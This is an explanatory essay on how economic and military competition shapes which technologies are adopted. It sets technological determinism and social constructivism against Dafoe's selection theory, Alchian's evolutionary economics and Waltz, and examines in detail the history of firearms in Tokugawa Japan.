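# How economic and military competition constrains which technologies are pursued

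## What does it mean to say that competition makes the decision?

Economic and military competition shapes technology because firms and states that adopt certain inventions gain an advantage over those that go without. Some scholars hold that this leaves decision-makers almost no choice, since whoever declines a useful machine loses ground to someone who builds it. Others answer that people choose technologies for their own reasons and then use competition as an excuse. The disagreement matters because companies and governments often defend a technology by saying that they had no choice.

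Here, *technology* means tools and machines and the skills, routines and organisations that make them work, so a railway includes its timetable. *Competition* means rivalry over something that the parties cannot all have, such as customers, investment, territory or safety from attack. *Selection* is the process by which some variants spread and others die out because of their traits, whether or not anyone intends the result. Competition often leads to selection, but not always. Two firms can compete for the same customers for decades without either one closing or changing what it sells.

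### Four meanings of "no choice"

Suppose a company makes home batteries. Its engineers want six more months to study a fault that may cause fires. A rival announces that its own battery will go on sale next month. The directors decide to ship at once, and later say they had no choice.

They might mean that the alternative was *impossible*. Delaying is seldom impossible, since the directors could have voted for it, but achieving the purpose of the delay may well be. If the rival's battery has the same fault, unsafe batteries will be in people's houses next month whatever this company does.

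Or they might mean *ruin*, that the company could have delayed but would have gone bankrupt before the six months were up. For a state, the equivalent is conquest or collapse. A weaker claim is that delay would have caused a *loss*. The company would have survived with fewer customers, as a state might survive with poorer defences. Such losses range from one bad quarter to near ruin, so their size matters a great deal, and "no choice" here means that the directors were unwilling to accept the loss.

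Finally, the directors may only have *believed* that one of these things was true. The rival may have found the same fault and been about to postpone its own date, or customers might have waited. Belief differs in kind from the others, because if the directors were right to expect ruin, the case is just one of ruin that they foresaw. It needs separate treatment because a mistaken belief can lead to the same decision as a real threat, and the directors may be unable to tell which they are facing.

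The answer also depends on who "we" are. An engineer who refuses to approve the battery may lose her job. Her employer would lose a few points of market share by waiting, and the industry would lose nothing if every firm waited. Someone at one level can truthfully say that refusing would ruin them, even when the level above could refuse with little loss.

### Technology with a logic of its own

Before anyone used competition as the main explanation for which technologies are pursued, a group of twentieth-century writers looked mainly to technology itself. *Technological determinism* is the family of views that technology largely follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it.

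In *The Technological Society*, which appeared in English in 1964, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about "technique", a category that covers organising an office as well as building an aircraft. He argued that the current state of technique determines the next step, and that a human being plays a part only as "an incidental cause". For example, households install units that flush their rubbish down the sink. The rubbish pollutes the rivers, and the bacteria that could break it down need large amounts of oxygen, so someone must work out how to oxygenate a river. Each technique creates a problem that only another technique can solve. Ellul thought that people remain necessary to this process, but that anyone with the training will do. This is an early statement of what is now called replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do what an actor declines to do.

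This is a sweeping claim of impossibility, but Ellul made it only about techniques as a whole. He granted that any particular technique can run into barriers, so we can't infer from the claim whether the battery company had to ship.

The American critic Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, located the compulsion in large organisations. He argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times: small-scale craft and farming under the worker's own direction, and centralised systems, which began with kings, work armies and bureaucracies around the fourth millennium BC. In the modern version, authority "lies in the system itself" rather than in a king, and even the managers and scientists who run the system cannot escape it. Everyone else goes along because of a "magnificent bribe", a share in plentiful food, transport, medicine and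 entertainment, on condition that they take what the system provides and ask for nothing else. Mumford meant this as a warning, not a prediction, and thought people could still cut the system back. The compulsion he describes is therefore looser than Ellul's, because it binds people who accepted the bargain to get the goods.

The political theorist Langdon Winner took up the theme again in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). According to *Technological Determinism*, a page of course notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Winner held that people may control individual developments but nobody controls innovation as a whole, and that much of modern change is an accumulation of unintended consequences to which everyone then adapts. Hess (2015) quotes Winner's later phrase "technological somnambulism", which describes how people sleepwalk through the remaking of their daily lives. The phrase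 also stops short of implying that control is impossible, since a sleepwalker could in principle wake up.

Robert Heilbroner defended a narrower claim in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technologies come in a fixed order, so no society can reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He allowed that some societies have no interest in developing production. His claim that skipping steps is strictly impossible is quite plausible, but it doesn't involve competition. The order of inventions limits what a firm can build this year without obliging it to build anything.

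### The reply from close up

A later generation of historians and sociologists thought that talk of technique and systems hid the people who made the decisions. Their position, *social constructivism*, is that social groups, their interests and their interpretations decide what form a technology takes. They studied inventions closely, through letters, meetings and abandoned prototypes, and found rival visions and dead ends where a determinist would expect a single line of development. Nobody knew at the outset, for example, what a bicycle would look like. By the 1990s social constructivism was the common view in the field. MIT STS (1994), the science, technology and society programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* by saying that historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally find social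 products, open to democratic control. An article in Perspectives on History (2014), the magazine of the American Historical Association, argued more bluntly that technology has human causes and would have no history without them.

The two camps were partly arguing about different claims. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, doubts that strict determinists, who believe in law-like technical progress, exist outside the popular media. He reads Ellul and Winner as arguing that technology advances unchecked because societies have stopped examining it politically and let innovators, businesses and markets sort good from bad. He quotes the historian Rosalind Williams, who says that people face "market determinism reified in a technological product". If she is right, the older writers noticed a real pressure but attributed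 it to technology instead of the market.

In a 1988 essay that reviewed about ten years of writing across several disciplines, the historian Thomas Misa tried to explain why competent scholars kept reaching opposite conclusions about whether technology shapes history. They ranged from business historians who credited technology with shaping the modern corporation to labour historians, who described workers limiting the effects of the machines that managers brought in, or rejecting them. Historians of cities, physical science and technology fell in between. Misa argued that scholars' positions depended mostly on the scale at which they worked. They gave machines a causal role in history when they took a large-scale view, but not when they worked at a small scale. He even called such a role impossible in small-scale studies.

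That finding is about scholars, and it leaves open which of them are right. Those who work at a large scale may credit machines with power because they don't examine the evidence closely enough to see the people involved. Those who work at a small scale may miss patterns that only appear across many decisions. Scholars may also pick the method that suits what they already believe. Misa returned to the problem two decades later in *Findings follow framings* (2009). He asked what anyone can claim to know about technology when the results follow from how the inquiry is framed, and proposed studies that move between small, middle and large scales on the same material.

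For the literature review in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe searched Google Scholar for the phrase "technological determinism" in three leading journals of the field and took the twenty highest-ranked results from each. He concluded that the phrase is mostly "a critic's term", which scholars use to dismiss other people's claims. His sample can support a conclusion about the phrase but little else, because it would miss an economic historian who thinks that steam power remade society but never uses the phrase, as well as anyone publishing outside those three journals. Military historians are a conspicuous gap, since their field has the most to contribute on how rivalry between states affects weapons. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that they have generally sidestepped the concept, even though soldiers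 and political leaders often treat technology as transformative.

### Free choices and a predictable whole

Dafoe proposes that both camps can be right, each at its own scale. He compares this to traffic. Each driver is free to choose when to leave and which road to take, and can give a private reason for the trip, yet the jam forms at the same junction at half past eight. No one ordered the jam, and even thorough interviews with the drivers would not reveal it.

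Dafoe gave a second comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He described a group of scientists who study waves. Some have shown that wind ripples the water, and others that rocks thrown into it make rings. Another travels the world and reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead and lowest when the Moon is near the horizon, but she has no idea how the Moon could cause this. Dafoe argued that her colleagues would be wrong to dismiss the pattern for that reason, but right to press her for a mechanism.

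Determinists had patterns of this sort but no mechanism to explain them. Dafoe listed several such patterns in the interview. Germany and Japan, devastated in the Second World War, returned to their pre-war path of growth in under ten years. The number of transistors on a chip has risen so regularly that engineers could predict it years ahead. Farming spread even though it seems to have lowered the health and welfare of the typical person over a very long stretch of history. Its spread would be hard to explain if history were just the sum of what people try to achieve. The case counts against the idea that a technology's success shows that people preferred it, but it is not decisive, since a few powerful people may have got what they wanted at the expense of the many. Dafoe grants that power and timing matter.

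Dafoe's proposed mechanism is competition. His theory, *military-economic adaptationism*, holds that under intense and prolonged economic or military competition, societies and their technologies evolve towards whatever wins that competition. Opponents of determinism have long said that technology merely opens a door and forces no one through it. Dafoe agrees, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology when it first appears. But once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

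Stated that way, the theory accepts that anyone can decline a technology, but claims that those who do will lose resources at first and may eventually cease to exist. The word "eventually" matters because a constraint that takes two centuries to take effect leaves several generations quite free. How fast it takes effect depends on conditions that Dafoe spells out and that vary from case to case.

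Constructivists have a good answer to this, which Dafoe stated himself. Wars and bankruptcies are rare, and competition works mostly through people who expect it and adjust beforehand, a process called vicarious selection. An observer who watches a general order a new weapon therefore sees only a man with ideas about national greatness, and could just as reasonably say that ideology drove the decision and competition had nothing to do with it. The Moon analogy fails here because much competitive pressure, unlike the Moon's pull on the water, acts through what people think their rivals will do. Separating the two explanations requires cases in which someone ignored the supposed pressure, because the outcome then shows whether it was there.

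### Who answers for the decision

Dotson objects to talk of inevitability because of its political effects. Such talk makes a change look natural, and so "shields those responsible for stewarding those changes from criticism". He takes an example from the historian Shane Hamilton's work on American farming. In the middle of the twentieth century, officials and companies used the word "agribusiness" to present large, centralised, industrial farms as the next stage of development, which left nothing to decide. Farm policy moved towards corporate subsidies, and people who now want smaller and less chemical-heavy farms have to fight arrangements that the earlier talk helped to put in place. Dotson describes a vicious circle in which citizens who believe that technology cannot be steered stop trying to steer it, and the lack of steering then seems to confirm their belief. He also points out that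 the belief fails as a general law, because many promising technologies were never taken up.

There is a similar disagreement about artificial intelligence. According to *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, academic specialists treat technology as something that society shapes, while nearly all influential Americans who speak about AI, including computer scientists, present it as in some basic way out of control. Critics of the AI companies add that such talk takes away citizens' ability to imagine the technology differently.

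Dafoe answers that people who want to change history are badly served by "a naive model of what's possible". Effort is wasted where the structure fully counteracts it, so reformers would do better to look for places where their efforts can have a lasting effect. He published the theory in 2015, well before becoming director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, the post he held by the time of the interview. The company clearly benefits from the idea that competition leaves developers little choice. That doesn't weaken the argument, but it is a reason to ask for evidence in each case.

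Dotson and Dafoe disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Dotson describes the effects of believing that a technology is inevitable, and Dafoe asks how often that belief is true. They disagree about whether it does more harm to excuse a decision that people could have made differently or to spend years campaigning against one that any officeholder would have made. Even when competition did constrain a decision, the people who made it still have something to answer for. If the battery company faced only a cost, its directors chose by weighing that cost against the risk of fire. If it faced ruin, one can still ask which of their earlier decisions left it with no reserves and a single product. Dafoe similarly advises asking at the start, before anyone has sunk the money, whether an investment will close off other paths.

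## How does competition select technologies that no one set out to choose?

A technology can spread through a whole population of firms or states even if most of them would rather do without it. Dafoe (2015) explained how this happens when three conditions hold. Economic or military competition has to be intense and lasting. New technology has to make possible new ways of organising a society, an army or a firm. And some of these arrangements have to give the groups that adopt them a competitive advantage.

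Any of these conditions can fail. The people of two valleys who neither trade nor fight with each other can farm however they like for centuries. A better violin string improves music but doesn't change armies or factories. Passenger airships made a new kind of travel possible in the 1920s and 1930s, but no country gained a lasting advantage from running them.

Where the conditions hold, Dafoe expects groups with the advantageous arrangement to make up a growing share of the population, because they conquer, outgrow or outbid the others. He expects the other groups to adapt, often by copying them. A long-run trend may also appear, such as one toward larger states or faster ships, but only if the same trait keeps bringing an advantage.

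Dafoe's own counterexample to steady trends is iron weapons. Bronze weapons tended to favor larger and more hierarchical states. Bronze requires copper and tin, which seldom occur in the same place, so whoever controlled long-distance trade also controlled the supply of good weapons. Iron ore is common. Once smiths had learned to work it, ordinary farmers and herders could afford weapons, and for a time smaller and less hierarchical societies had the advantage. Large states regained it later, when Assyria and Rome armed large, disciplined armies with iron. Historians dispute how much iron contributed to the fall of the Bronze Age palaces around 1200 BC, because it came into common use mostly after they had fallen. Even so, competition was fierce throughout, while the kind of society that did well in it changed. Dafoe can therefore predict that societies will adapt to competition without predicting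 a direction.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe noted that the most energy any civilisation can process has grown over a very long time, as have the height of buildings, the durability of materials and the speed of transport. These trends are weaker evidence of selection than they seem, because most of them are records. The record for the tallest building can only go up, and it would rise over the centuries even if builders chose heights at random, as long as they remembered what earlier builders knew. To show selection, we would need evidence that the typical society changed in the same direction and that societies without the trait fell behind.

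### How many years before the pressure bites

How much freedom the theory leaves people depends on the strength of selection. Suppose that 1 percent of the firms in a country have adopted a new machine and 99 percent have not, so the ratio of adopters to non-adopters is 1 to 99. Suppose also that this ratio grows by 5 percent a year. After t years it will be

(1/99) × 1.05^t

and adopters will make up half of all firms when it reaches 1. That takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 years, which is 4.595 ÷ 0.0488, or about 94. If the ratio grows by 20 percent a year, the sum becomes 4.595 ÷ 0.182, or about 25 years.

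| Yearly growth of the ratio | Adopters after 30 years | Years until half have adopted | Years until 99 percent have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.3 percent | 462 | 924 |
| 5 percent | 4.2 percent | 94 | 188 |
| 20 percent | 71 percent | 25 | 50 |

At 5 percent, someone who dislikes the machine can work for thirty years in a trade where only one firm in twenty-four uses it, but at 20 percent, most of the trade would change owners or methods before that person retired.

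The pressure on the firms that hold out also grows over time. Each year their share of the total falls by roughly 5 percent multiplied by the adopters' share. In the first year the loss is a twentieth of one percent, too small to notice among the ordinary ups and downs of business, and it stays below half a percent for the first 49 years. By the time adopters are half the population, the holdouts are losing about 2.4 percent of their share a year, and when adopters reach 90 percent the loss is about 4.3 percent. The loss grows because holdouts compete against adopters more often as more firms use the machine, even though the machine itself has not improved. The founders of these firms and their children can therefore decide almost freely whether to adopt it, but their grandchildren face a real constraint. An agreement to do without the machine would have required the least sacrifice in the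 early decades, when hardly anyone felt the need for one.

Adopters of a technology can outgrow holdouts without any holdout going bankrupt. If adopters grow by 6 percent a year and holdouts by 1 percent, the ratio of adopters to holdouts grows by about 5 percent a year, even though the holdouts also get richer. Whether the holdouts should worry depends on what they are competing for. A farmer whose harvest grows more slowly than his neighbour's still eats better than before, but a state whose army falls behind in the same way may lose the next war.

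The calculation's main weakness is that it holds the advantage constant. A real advantage may shrink when holdouts cut costs some other way, or grow when suppliers stop making parts for the old machines.

### Winning without knowing why

Long before Dafoe wrote, economists had explained how selection can work without foresight. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) objected to the usual assumption that firms maximise their profits. When the future is uncertain, any course of action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges for different actions overlap. Nobody can tell beforehand which action will be the most profitable, so "maximise profits" is useless as an instruction. Firms that make a profit still stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. To survive, a firm doesn't have to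 maximise its profits. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the prize in a race goes to the fastest runner even if all of them are loafing.

Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller knows. People may later call the travellers on that road wise and efficient, when they were only lucky. Alchian wrote that survivors may look as if they had adapted to their surroundings, when the truth may be that "the environment has adopted them". If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too, even though no driver has changed course, because cars stranded on that road can start again.

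Competition can spread a technology for reasons that played no part in the decision to adopt it. A baker might buy a larger oven because she likes the look of it. If the oven also halves her fuel bill, she can open a second shop, and in twenty years most of the town's bread may come from large ovens. Lower fuel costs would then explain why large ovens are common, even though she bought hers for its looks.

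Luck can also produce long survival, which Alchian illustrated with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. According to Alchian, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if players left the game to their heirs, a dozen would be playing after a thousand. The standard formula gives somewhat lower figures, about eighty pairs and eight. A firm may likewise last a century through luck, without having done anything well. To judge whether competition selected a firm, or a machine that is now in use everywhere, one needs to know how many others started out alongside it and what happened to them.

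Selection needs traits that last, a condition the Chicago story leaves out. If every traveller picked a new road at random each morning, those who found petrol on Monday would do no better than anyone else on Tuesday. The economist Sidney Winter raised this problem in the 1960s, and he and Richard Nelson proposed an answer in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that firms run on routines, which are settled ways of producing, pricing, hiring and deciding what to research. Routines persist because employees know them and because changing them is expensive and disruptive. A profitable firm expands and takes its routines with it. When a firm's profits fall below what its managers find acceptable, it looks for better routines by varying its own methods or copying another firm's.

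Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such firms and compared it with figures for the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output, capital and wages followed broadly similar paths in both, although no simulated firm ever calculated its best choice. Steady growth in the totals is therefore not evidence of foresight. The match doesn't show that real firms behave this way, because economists had already fitted the same figures with a model in which firms do calculate. Nelson and Winter's account also explains why a bad routine can last so long when competition is weak, since a firm that still makes acceptable profits has no reason to search for a better one.

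### Layers of selection

Ideas face other selection pressures besides the market. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he thinks of selection as working in layers. Two people who invent a new kind of art in a workshop can make it as they please, but to spread it everywhere they need money and must not provoke too much opposition from other groups. Dafoe puts psychology and other local influences at the bottom, culture above them, and economic and military competition above culture. In his doctoral thesis he put the natural environment at the top, because a civilisation can succeed in economic and military competition and still exhaust the land it depends on.

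These layers work at very different speeds. The inventor of a new irrigation method, for example, may give it up in an afternoon because it seems unworkable. Her neighbours may refuse it for years because it violates their customs for sharing water. If they accept it, they will learn within a few harvests whether it is profitable. A war that tests whether the valley, now richer, can also defend itself may come once in a century, and the salt that the water leaves behind may take several centuries to ruin the soil. Each layer can overturn the result of the one below, so a method can succeed for generations before it fails.

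An inventor's own circle rejects most ideas before generals or bankers can consider them, which leaves much for social constructivists to explain. Dafoe accepts this, and his 2015 paper presents military-economic adaptationism as one case of a broader theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*, which also allows for constructivist accounts.

Two layers can also conflict for decades. Dafoe gives an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power. Britain at first had many small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited the British idea of democracy because they left localities in charge. When the costs became excessive, Britain moved to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, which seems too late, since Parliament created a Central Electricity Board in 1926 and most of the first grid was working by the mid-1930s. The First World War had already shown how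 wasteful the small stations were. On either date, Britain kept the system it preferred for some forty years and paid more for electricity as a result. It eventually changed systems because of the cost, though it was never close to ruin.

### The wind tunnel

The slower layers affect everyday decisions mainly because people adjust before bankruptcy or invasion forces them to. This is called vicarious selection, an idea that owes much to the psychologist Donald Campbell. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, applied it to aircraft in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Engineers find good wings by trial and error, but they test models in a wind tunnel, where errors do little harm, rather than whole aircraft in flight. They measure lift and drag and discard the shapes that do badly. The Wright brothers built a small tunnel in 1901, after their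 gliders produced less lift than expected, and tested well over a hundred shapes in it.

Aircraft engineers measure lift rather than beauty because a bad wing can cause a crash. That danger shapes their whole procedure, but a visitor to the laboratory wouldn't see it. She would see engineers arguing about shapes and settling on one partly because of cost, habit and taste, and she might conclude that they chose freely. After a few generations, even the engineers may lose sight of the danger. A student learns that a good wing has certain proportions, comes to find them handsome, and later defends them out of professional pride.

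Similarly, a general may order weapons because he believes in national greatness, and that belief may have become common because countries that held it armed themselves in time to survive. If so, historians who say that ideology drove the decision are right, and competition explains where the ideology came from. The weakness of this explanation is that one could say the same about any popular belief in a country that still exists.

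The comparison with wind tunnels also has a limit. Air flows differently around a small model than around a full-sized wing, so tunnel results can mislead. Engineers learned to correct for this by comparing the results with real flights, which soon numbered in the thousands. General staffs that run war games and boards that study forecasts have far fewer real wars and market collapses to check them against. Their models may therefore stay wrong for a long time, and what they adopt in the meantime may be useless in the competition they are preparing for.

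### How states come to resemble each other

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of this process among states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states, so each has to look after itself. Waltz argued that states therefore compete, and those that compete badly suffer. They are also socialised, meaning that they learn how other states behave and come to behave the same way. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the book, states therefore resemble each other more in their conduct than in their culture, form of government or history. Military practices are a main example.

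On this view, governments worry first about what others can do to them, and only later about what others intend. The weaker of two rivals should therefore raise its military spending faster, even if it has no particular reason to expect an attack. Waltz's theory also predicts that states will do things that seem out of character. The lecture notes give as examples the alliance between republican France and tsarist Russia, and the large military budgets of the United States after the Second World War. Waltz pointed to the Bolsheviks, who scorned conventional diplomacy when they took power in 1917 but were practising it within five years.

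Alchian could leave motives out of his theory because thousands of firms were failing and others were taking their place. There are only a few great powers at any time, and most of them last for generations, so Waltz's theory has to rely mostly on imitation instead. Historians and political scientists have challenged explanations of this kind mainly by questioning whether imitation can explain that much.

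### Small numbers and three cigars

Bendor and Shapiro (2018), in *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries*, argue that chance matters more in war than in other areas of policy. War has few players, so luck doesn't average out. Armies are also tightly integrated, so a small accident can affect the whole organisation. Because no higher authority limits the damage, the effects can spread through the international system.

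Competition selects better technologies less reliably when there are few competitors. Suppose that a new weapon gives its owner a 60 percent chance of winning any war against a state without it. Over a hundred separate wars, the better-armed side has less than a 2 percent chance of winning fewer than half. In a single war, it has a 40 percent chance of losing. If it loses, an observer could easily conclude that the weapon was worthless, even though it is just as good as in the first case, and the state may not survive to try again.

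A small accident may have had large effects on the American Civil War. In September 1862, Union soldiers in Maryland found a copy of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's orders wrapped around three cigars. The Union commander learned that Lee had divided his army, moved against him, and ended the invasion at the battle of Antietam. The British cabinet, which had been discussing whether to mediate between the two sides, then held back. Historians disagree about how closely these events depended on each other. The Union was far more industrial and had a great advantage in a long war, but the discovery of the orders may have helped ensure that the war was long.

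Still, Bendor and Shapiro's argument weakens some of Dafoe's predictions more than others. Both sides in the Civil War used railways, telegraphs and rifled muskets, so these would have spread whoever had won. But only the Confederacy was fighting to preserve slavery, so slavery's future depended a great deal on the outcome. Chance therefore has less effect on tools that every contender already uses than on ways of living that only one of them defends. Dafoe's theory is meant to cover both, but its predictions about the tools are much more reliable.

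The military historian Alex Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, goes further and concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. He wants historians to use more careful words and drop this argument. Dafoe could accept that without changing his theory much, because a theory of selection only requires that some outcomes be more likely than others. But he wrote in 2015 that competition confines societies to "deterministic paths", which looks too strong in light of Bendor and Shapiro, at least for wars between a few large states.

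### The states that didn't die

Selection by elimination has happened among states. Gennaioli and Voth's *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2011) notes that Europe had hundreds of small states and principalities with weak central governments in 1500, and that a handful of powerful, centralised states had replaced them by 1800. The paper offers a model to explain both this change and why the survivors grew so different from each other. As war becomes more expensive in the model, rulers of cohesive countries build stronger governments that can raise more money. Rulers of divided countries would have to spend so much on overcoming resistance at home that they do better to drop out of the competition. The same pressure therefore strengthens some states and leaves others weak. This result doesn't fit the view that competition makes all states alike, but it does fit a theory in which some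 states also lose.

That process took three centuries, however, and it has since slowed. Waltz admitted that few states die while many firms do, and he offered to bet that the United States, the Soviet Union and even Uganda would outlast Ford, IBM and Shell. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later without being conquered, and the three companies are still trading, but he was right about states in general. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed since 1816. Sixty-six of them had died, fifty by violence, and very few of the violent deaths came after 1945. She also found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die, and a state's location has nothing to do with which technologies it adopted.

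A state can survive even a crushing defeat. Paraguay fought Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870 and mobilised more of its society than they did. It lost the war, one of the deadliest of the century, but still exists.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, raised the objection using present-day Britain as an example. The country has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of a French invasion presumably doesn't determine its housing policy or the layout of its cities. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal and that the world has much more of a common culture than it did a century ago, both of which could weaken this layer of selection. But he said it has not gone away, because in Britain, the United States and most other countries, a warning that the nation may fall behind an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics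 and can get reforms passed.

He is probably right about the politics, but such warnings work whether or not they are true. Their success shows that governments believe in the competition, or find it useful to say they do. It doesn't show that a government would have suffered for ignoring them. For British housing policy, the better answer is that Dafoe's theory makes no prediction, because one of its conditions, intense competition, is missing.

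### Could anything prove it wrong?

Selection can continue even when few states are destroyed, because governments copy what has worked for others and change course before a defeat forces them to. But this explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome after the event, so it doesn't explain any of them. On this account, a country that adopts a weapon after losing a war was responding to competition, and one that adopts it in peacetime was anticipating competition. If a country doesn't adopt the weapon, competition must have been too weak, or not enough time has passed.

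The theory is also circular if "advantage" just means whatever the survivors had, because advantageous technologies then survive by definition. Dafoe has to define the advantage before looking at who won. For a gun it might be range and rate of fire, and for a power station the cost of a unit of electricity. The theory can then be tested. States and firms exposed to competition should adopt a technology sooner than sheltered ones. Exposed states and firms that hold out should lose territory, customers or income that they would otherwise have kept. And people who adopted a technology because of competition should lose interest in it when the advantage disappears, even if their beliefs about national greatness are unchanged.

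Learning is harder to separate from admiration. Dafoe grants that communities imitate those they look up to, and that admiration tends to go with wealth and power. A general who copies the strongest army may have worked out why it wins, or may only want to look like it. We can sometimes tell which from what he copies. After Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1871, other countries adopted Prussian methods of conscription and staff planning, which had plausibly helped to win the war. The British and American armies also adopted a version of the Prussian spiked helmet, which nobody thought had contributed to the victory. When useful and useless features spread together, admiration explains at least part of the spread, and the useful ones would probably have spread more slowly on their merits alone.

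The theory can be shown wrong, but mainly by comparing groups of firms or states that differ in how exposed they are to competitive pressure. A single decision by a country that anticipated the pressure can rarely test it. Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had acted against what military competition seemed to require, and settled on Japan, which gave up most of its firearms while the sea protected it.

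## What does Japan's retreat from firearms show?

Japan did not give up the gun, although that is the most famous part of the story Dafoe told 80,000 Hours. In his account, Japan had firearms in the sixteenth century and then turned away from them for about two hundred years. He finds the case unusually clean because Japan chose freely and had a long reprieve until force ended it. Much of the rest of his account is accurate.

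### Two muskets and a swordsmith

In 1543 a storm drove Portuguese traders to Tanegashima, an island off southern Japan. The island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a local sword maker to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. Japan was then divided among regional warlords called *daimyo*, who had been fighting each other since the 1470s.

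The changes that gave Japan huge infantry armies and a single government within sixty years of the musket's arrival in 1543 seem to have begun before it arrived. Muskets didn't matter much in battle until the early 1560s, so if they had caused these changes, the changes should have come well after 1543. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, found that daimyo were already paying standing armies and governing their lands closely in the decades after 1477. One set of house rules from about 1481 advised a lord to buy a hundred spears instead of one famous sword. By the 1540s and 1550s a single domain could field tens of thousands of men, where armies had once numbered in the hundreds. Morillo admits that firm figures for the earliest armies are scarce, but the order of events seems clear. Competition already favoured disciplined foot soldiers, and their commanders only had to replace some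 of the bows with muskets.

The wars ended in 1615, when the Tokugawa family destroyed its last serious rivals at Osaka. Tokugawa shoguns, or military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2016) describes how the shoguns controlled the daimyo by using spies and inspectors and by holding the daimyo's wives and heirs hostage in Edo, now Tokyo. The shoguns also banned Christianity, forbade Japanese ships to sail abroad, and admitted only Chinese and Dutch ships to Nagasaki, the one major port open to foreign trade.

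### The guns in the villages

According to Dafoe, the shogunate gathered everyone who could make guns in one place and paid them not to make any, until the skill was lost in Japan. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, gave a similar account in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. He argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free.

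*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains why historians in Japan reject this. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand in their weapons, including guns, but his officials mainly wanted to stop them carrying swords, which marked the samurai, the warrior class. Peasants kept their guns to protect crops from boar and deer. The domains registered these guns, and some of the counts survive.

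| Place | Year | Guns held by peasants | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parts of Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 | 2,173 in 1641 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | more than 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's samurai |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436, among 955 households | 586 in 1836 |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 | 80 that its lord had to keep ready for the shogun in 1633 |

Even a rebellion didn't disarm villagers for long. After peasants in the south-west rose against their lords in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu took 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate then removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and his successor returned the guns in 1639. Villagers did much of the policing of guns themselves. In one case they refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because they thought him selfish, and gave it to a neighbour they trusted.

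Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, gives an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in circulation at any one time, or about one for every 150 to 200 people in a population of around 30 million. The estimate is rough, but even a tenth as many guns would mean that Japan had not forgotten the technology. The wiki also cites the historian David Howell's argument that country people came to see guns more as farm equipment than as weapons.

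The samurai didn't despise guns either. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) found that shooting became one of the recognised martial arts, with its own schools, and that lords displayed firearms at weddings, funerals and New Year celebrations. In the 1820s a Dutchman living in Nagasaki watched the governor ride out to hunt with so many heavy guns that the outing looked to him like a military inspection.

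### What survives of the argument

Japan did fall behind Europe in military technology. Lauro accepts that gun production and military technology declined because of peace, restrictions on weapons and limited foreign contact, although gunsmiths kept working and the shogun's arsenals kept growing. Morillo also found that the rapid development of weapons almost stopped after unification. By 1850 the ordinary Japanese gun was still a matchlock, which fires when a smouldering cord touches the powder. European armies had replaced matchlocks long before and were beginning to issue rifles to ordinary infantry.

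The corrected history fits Dafoe's theory better than the legend does, but it supports a weaker claim. If guns had spread because of war, their owners should have lost interest in improving them once the wars ended, and they did. The remaining uses, such as scaring boar and impressing crowds, didn't require a better gun. But one of Dafoe's conditions is intense competition, which had ended inside Japan, so the samurai who let the musket stagnate weren't defying it. Nobody had refused the gun, so the case can't show that competition defeats a deliberate refusal.

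The shogunate deliberately restricted weapons and foreign contact because a well-armed daimyo with a foreign supplier was the person most likely to overthrow it. Historians are right to explain the restrictions by domestic power, but this doesn't explain why the shogunate could safely maintain a policy that left the whole country with outdated weapons.

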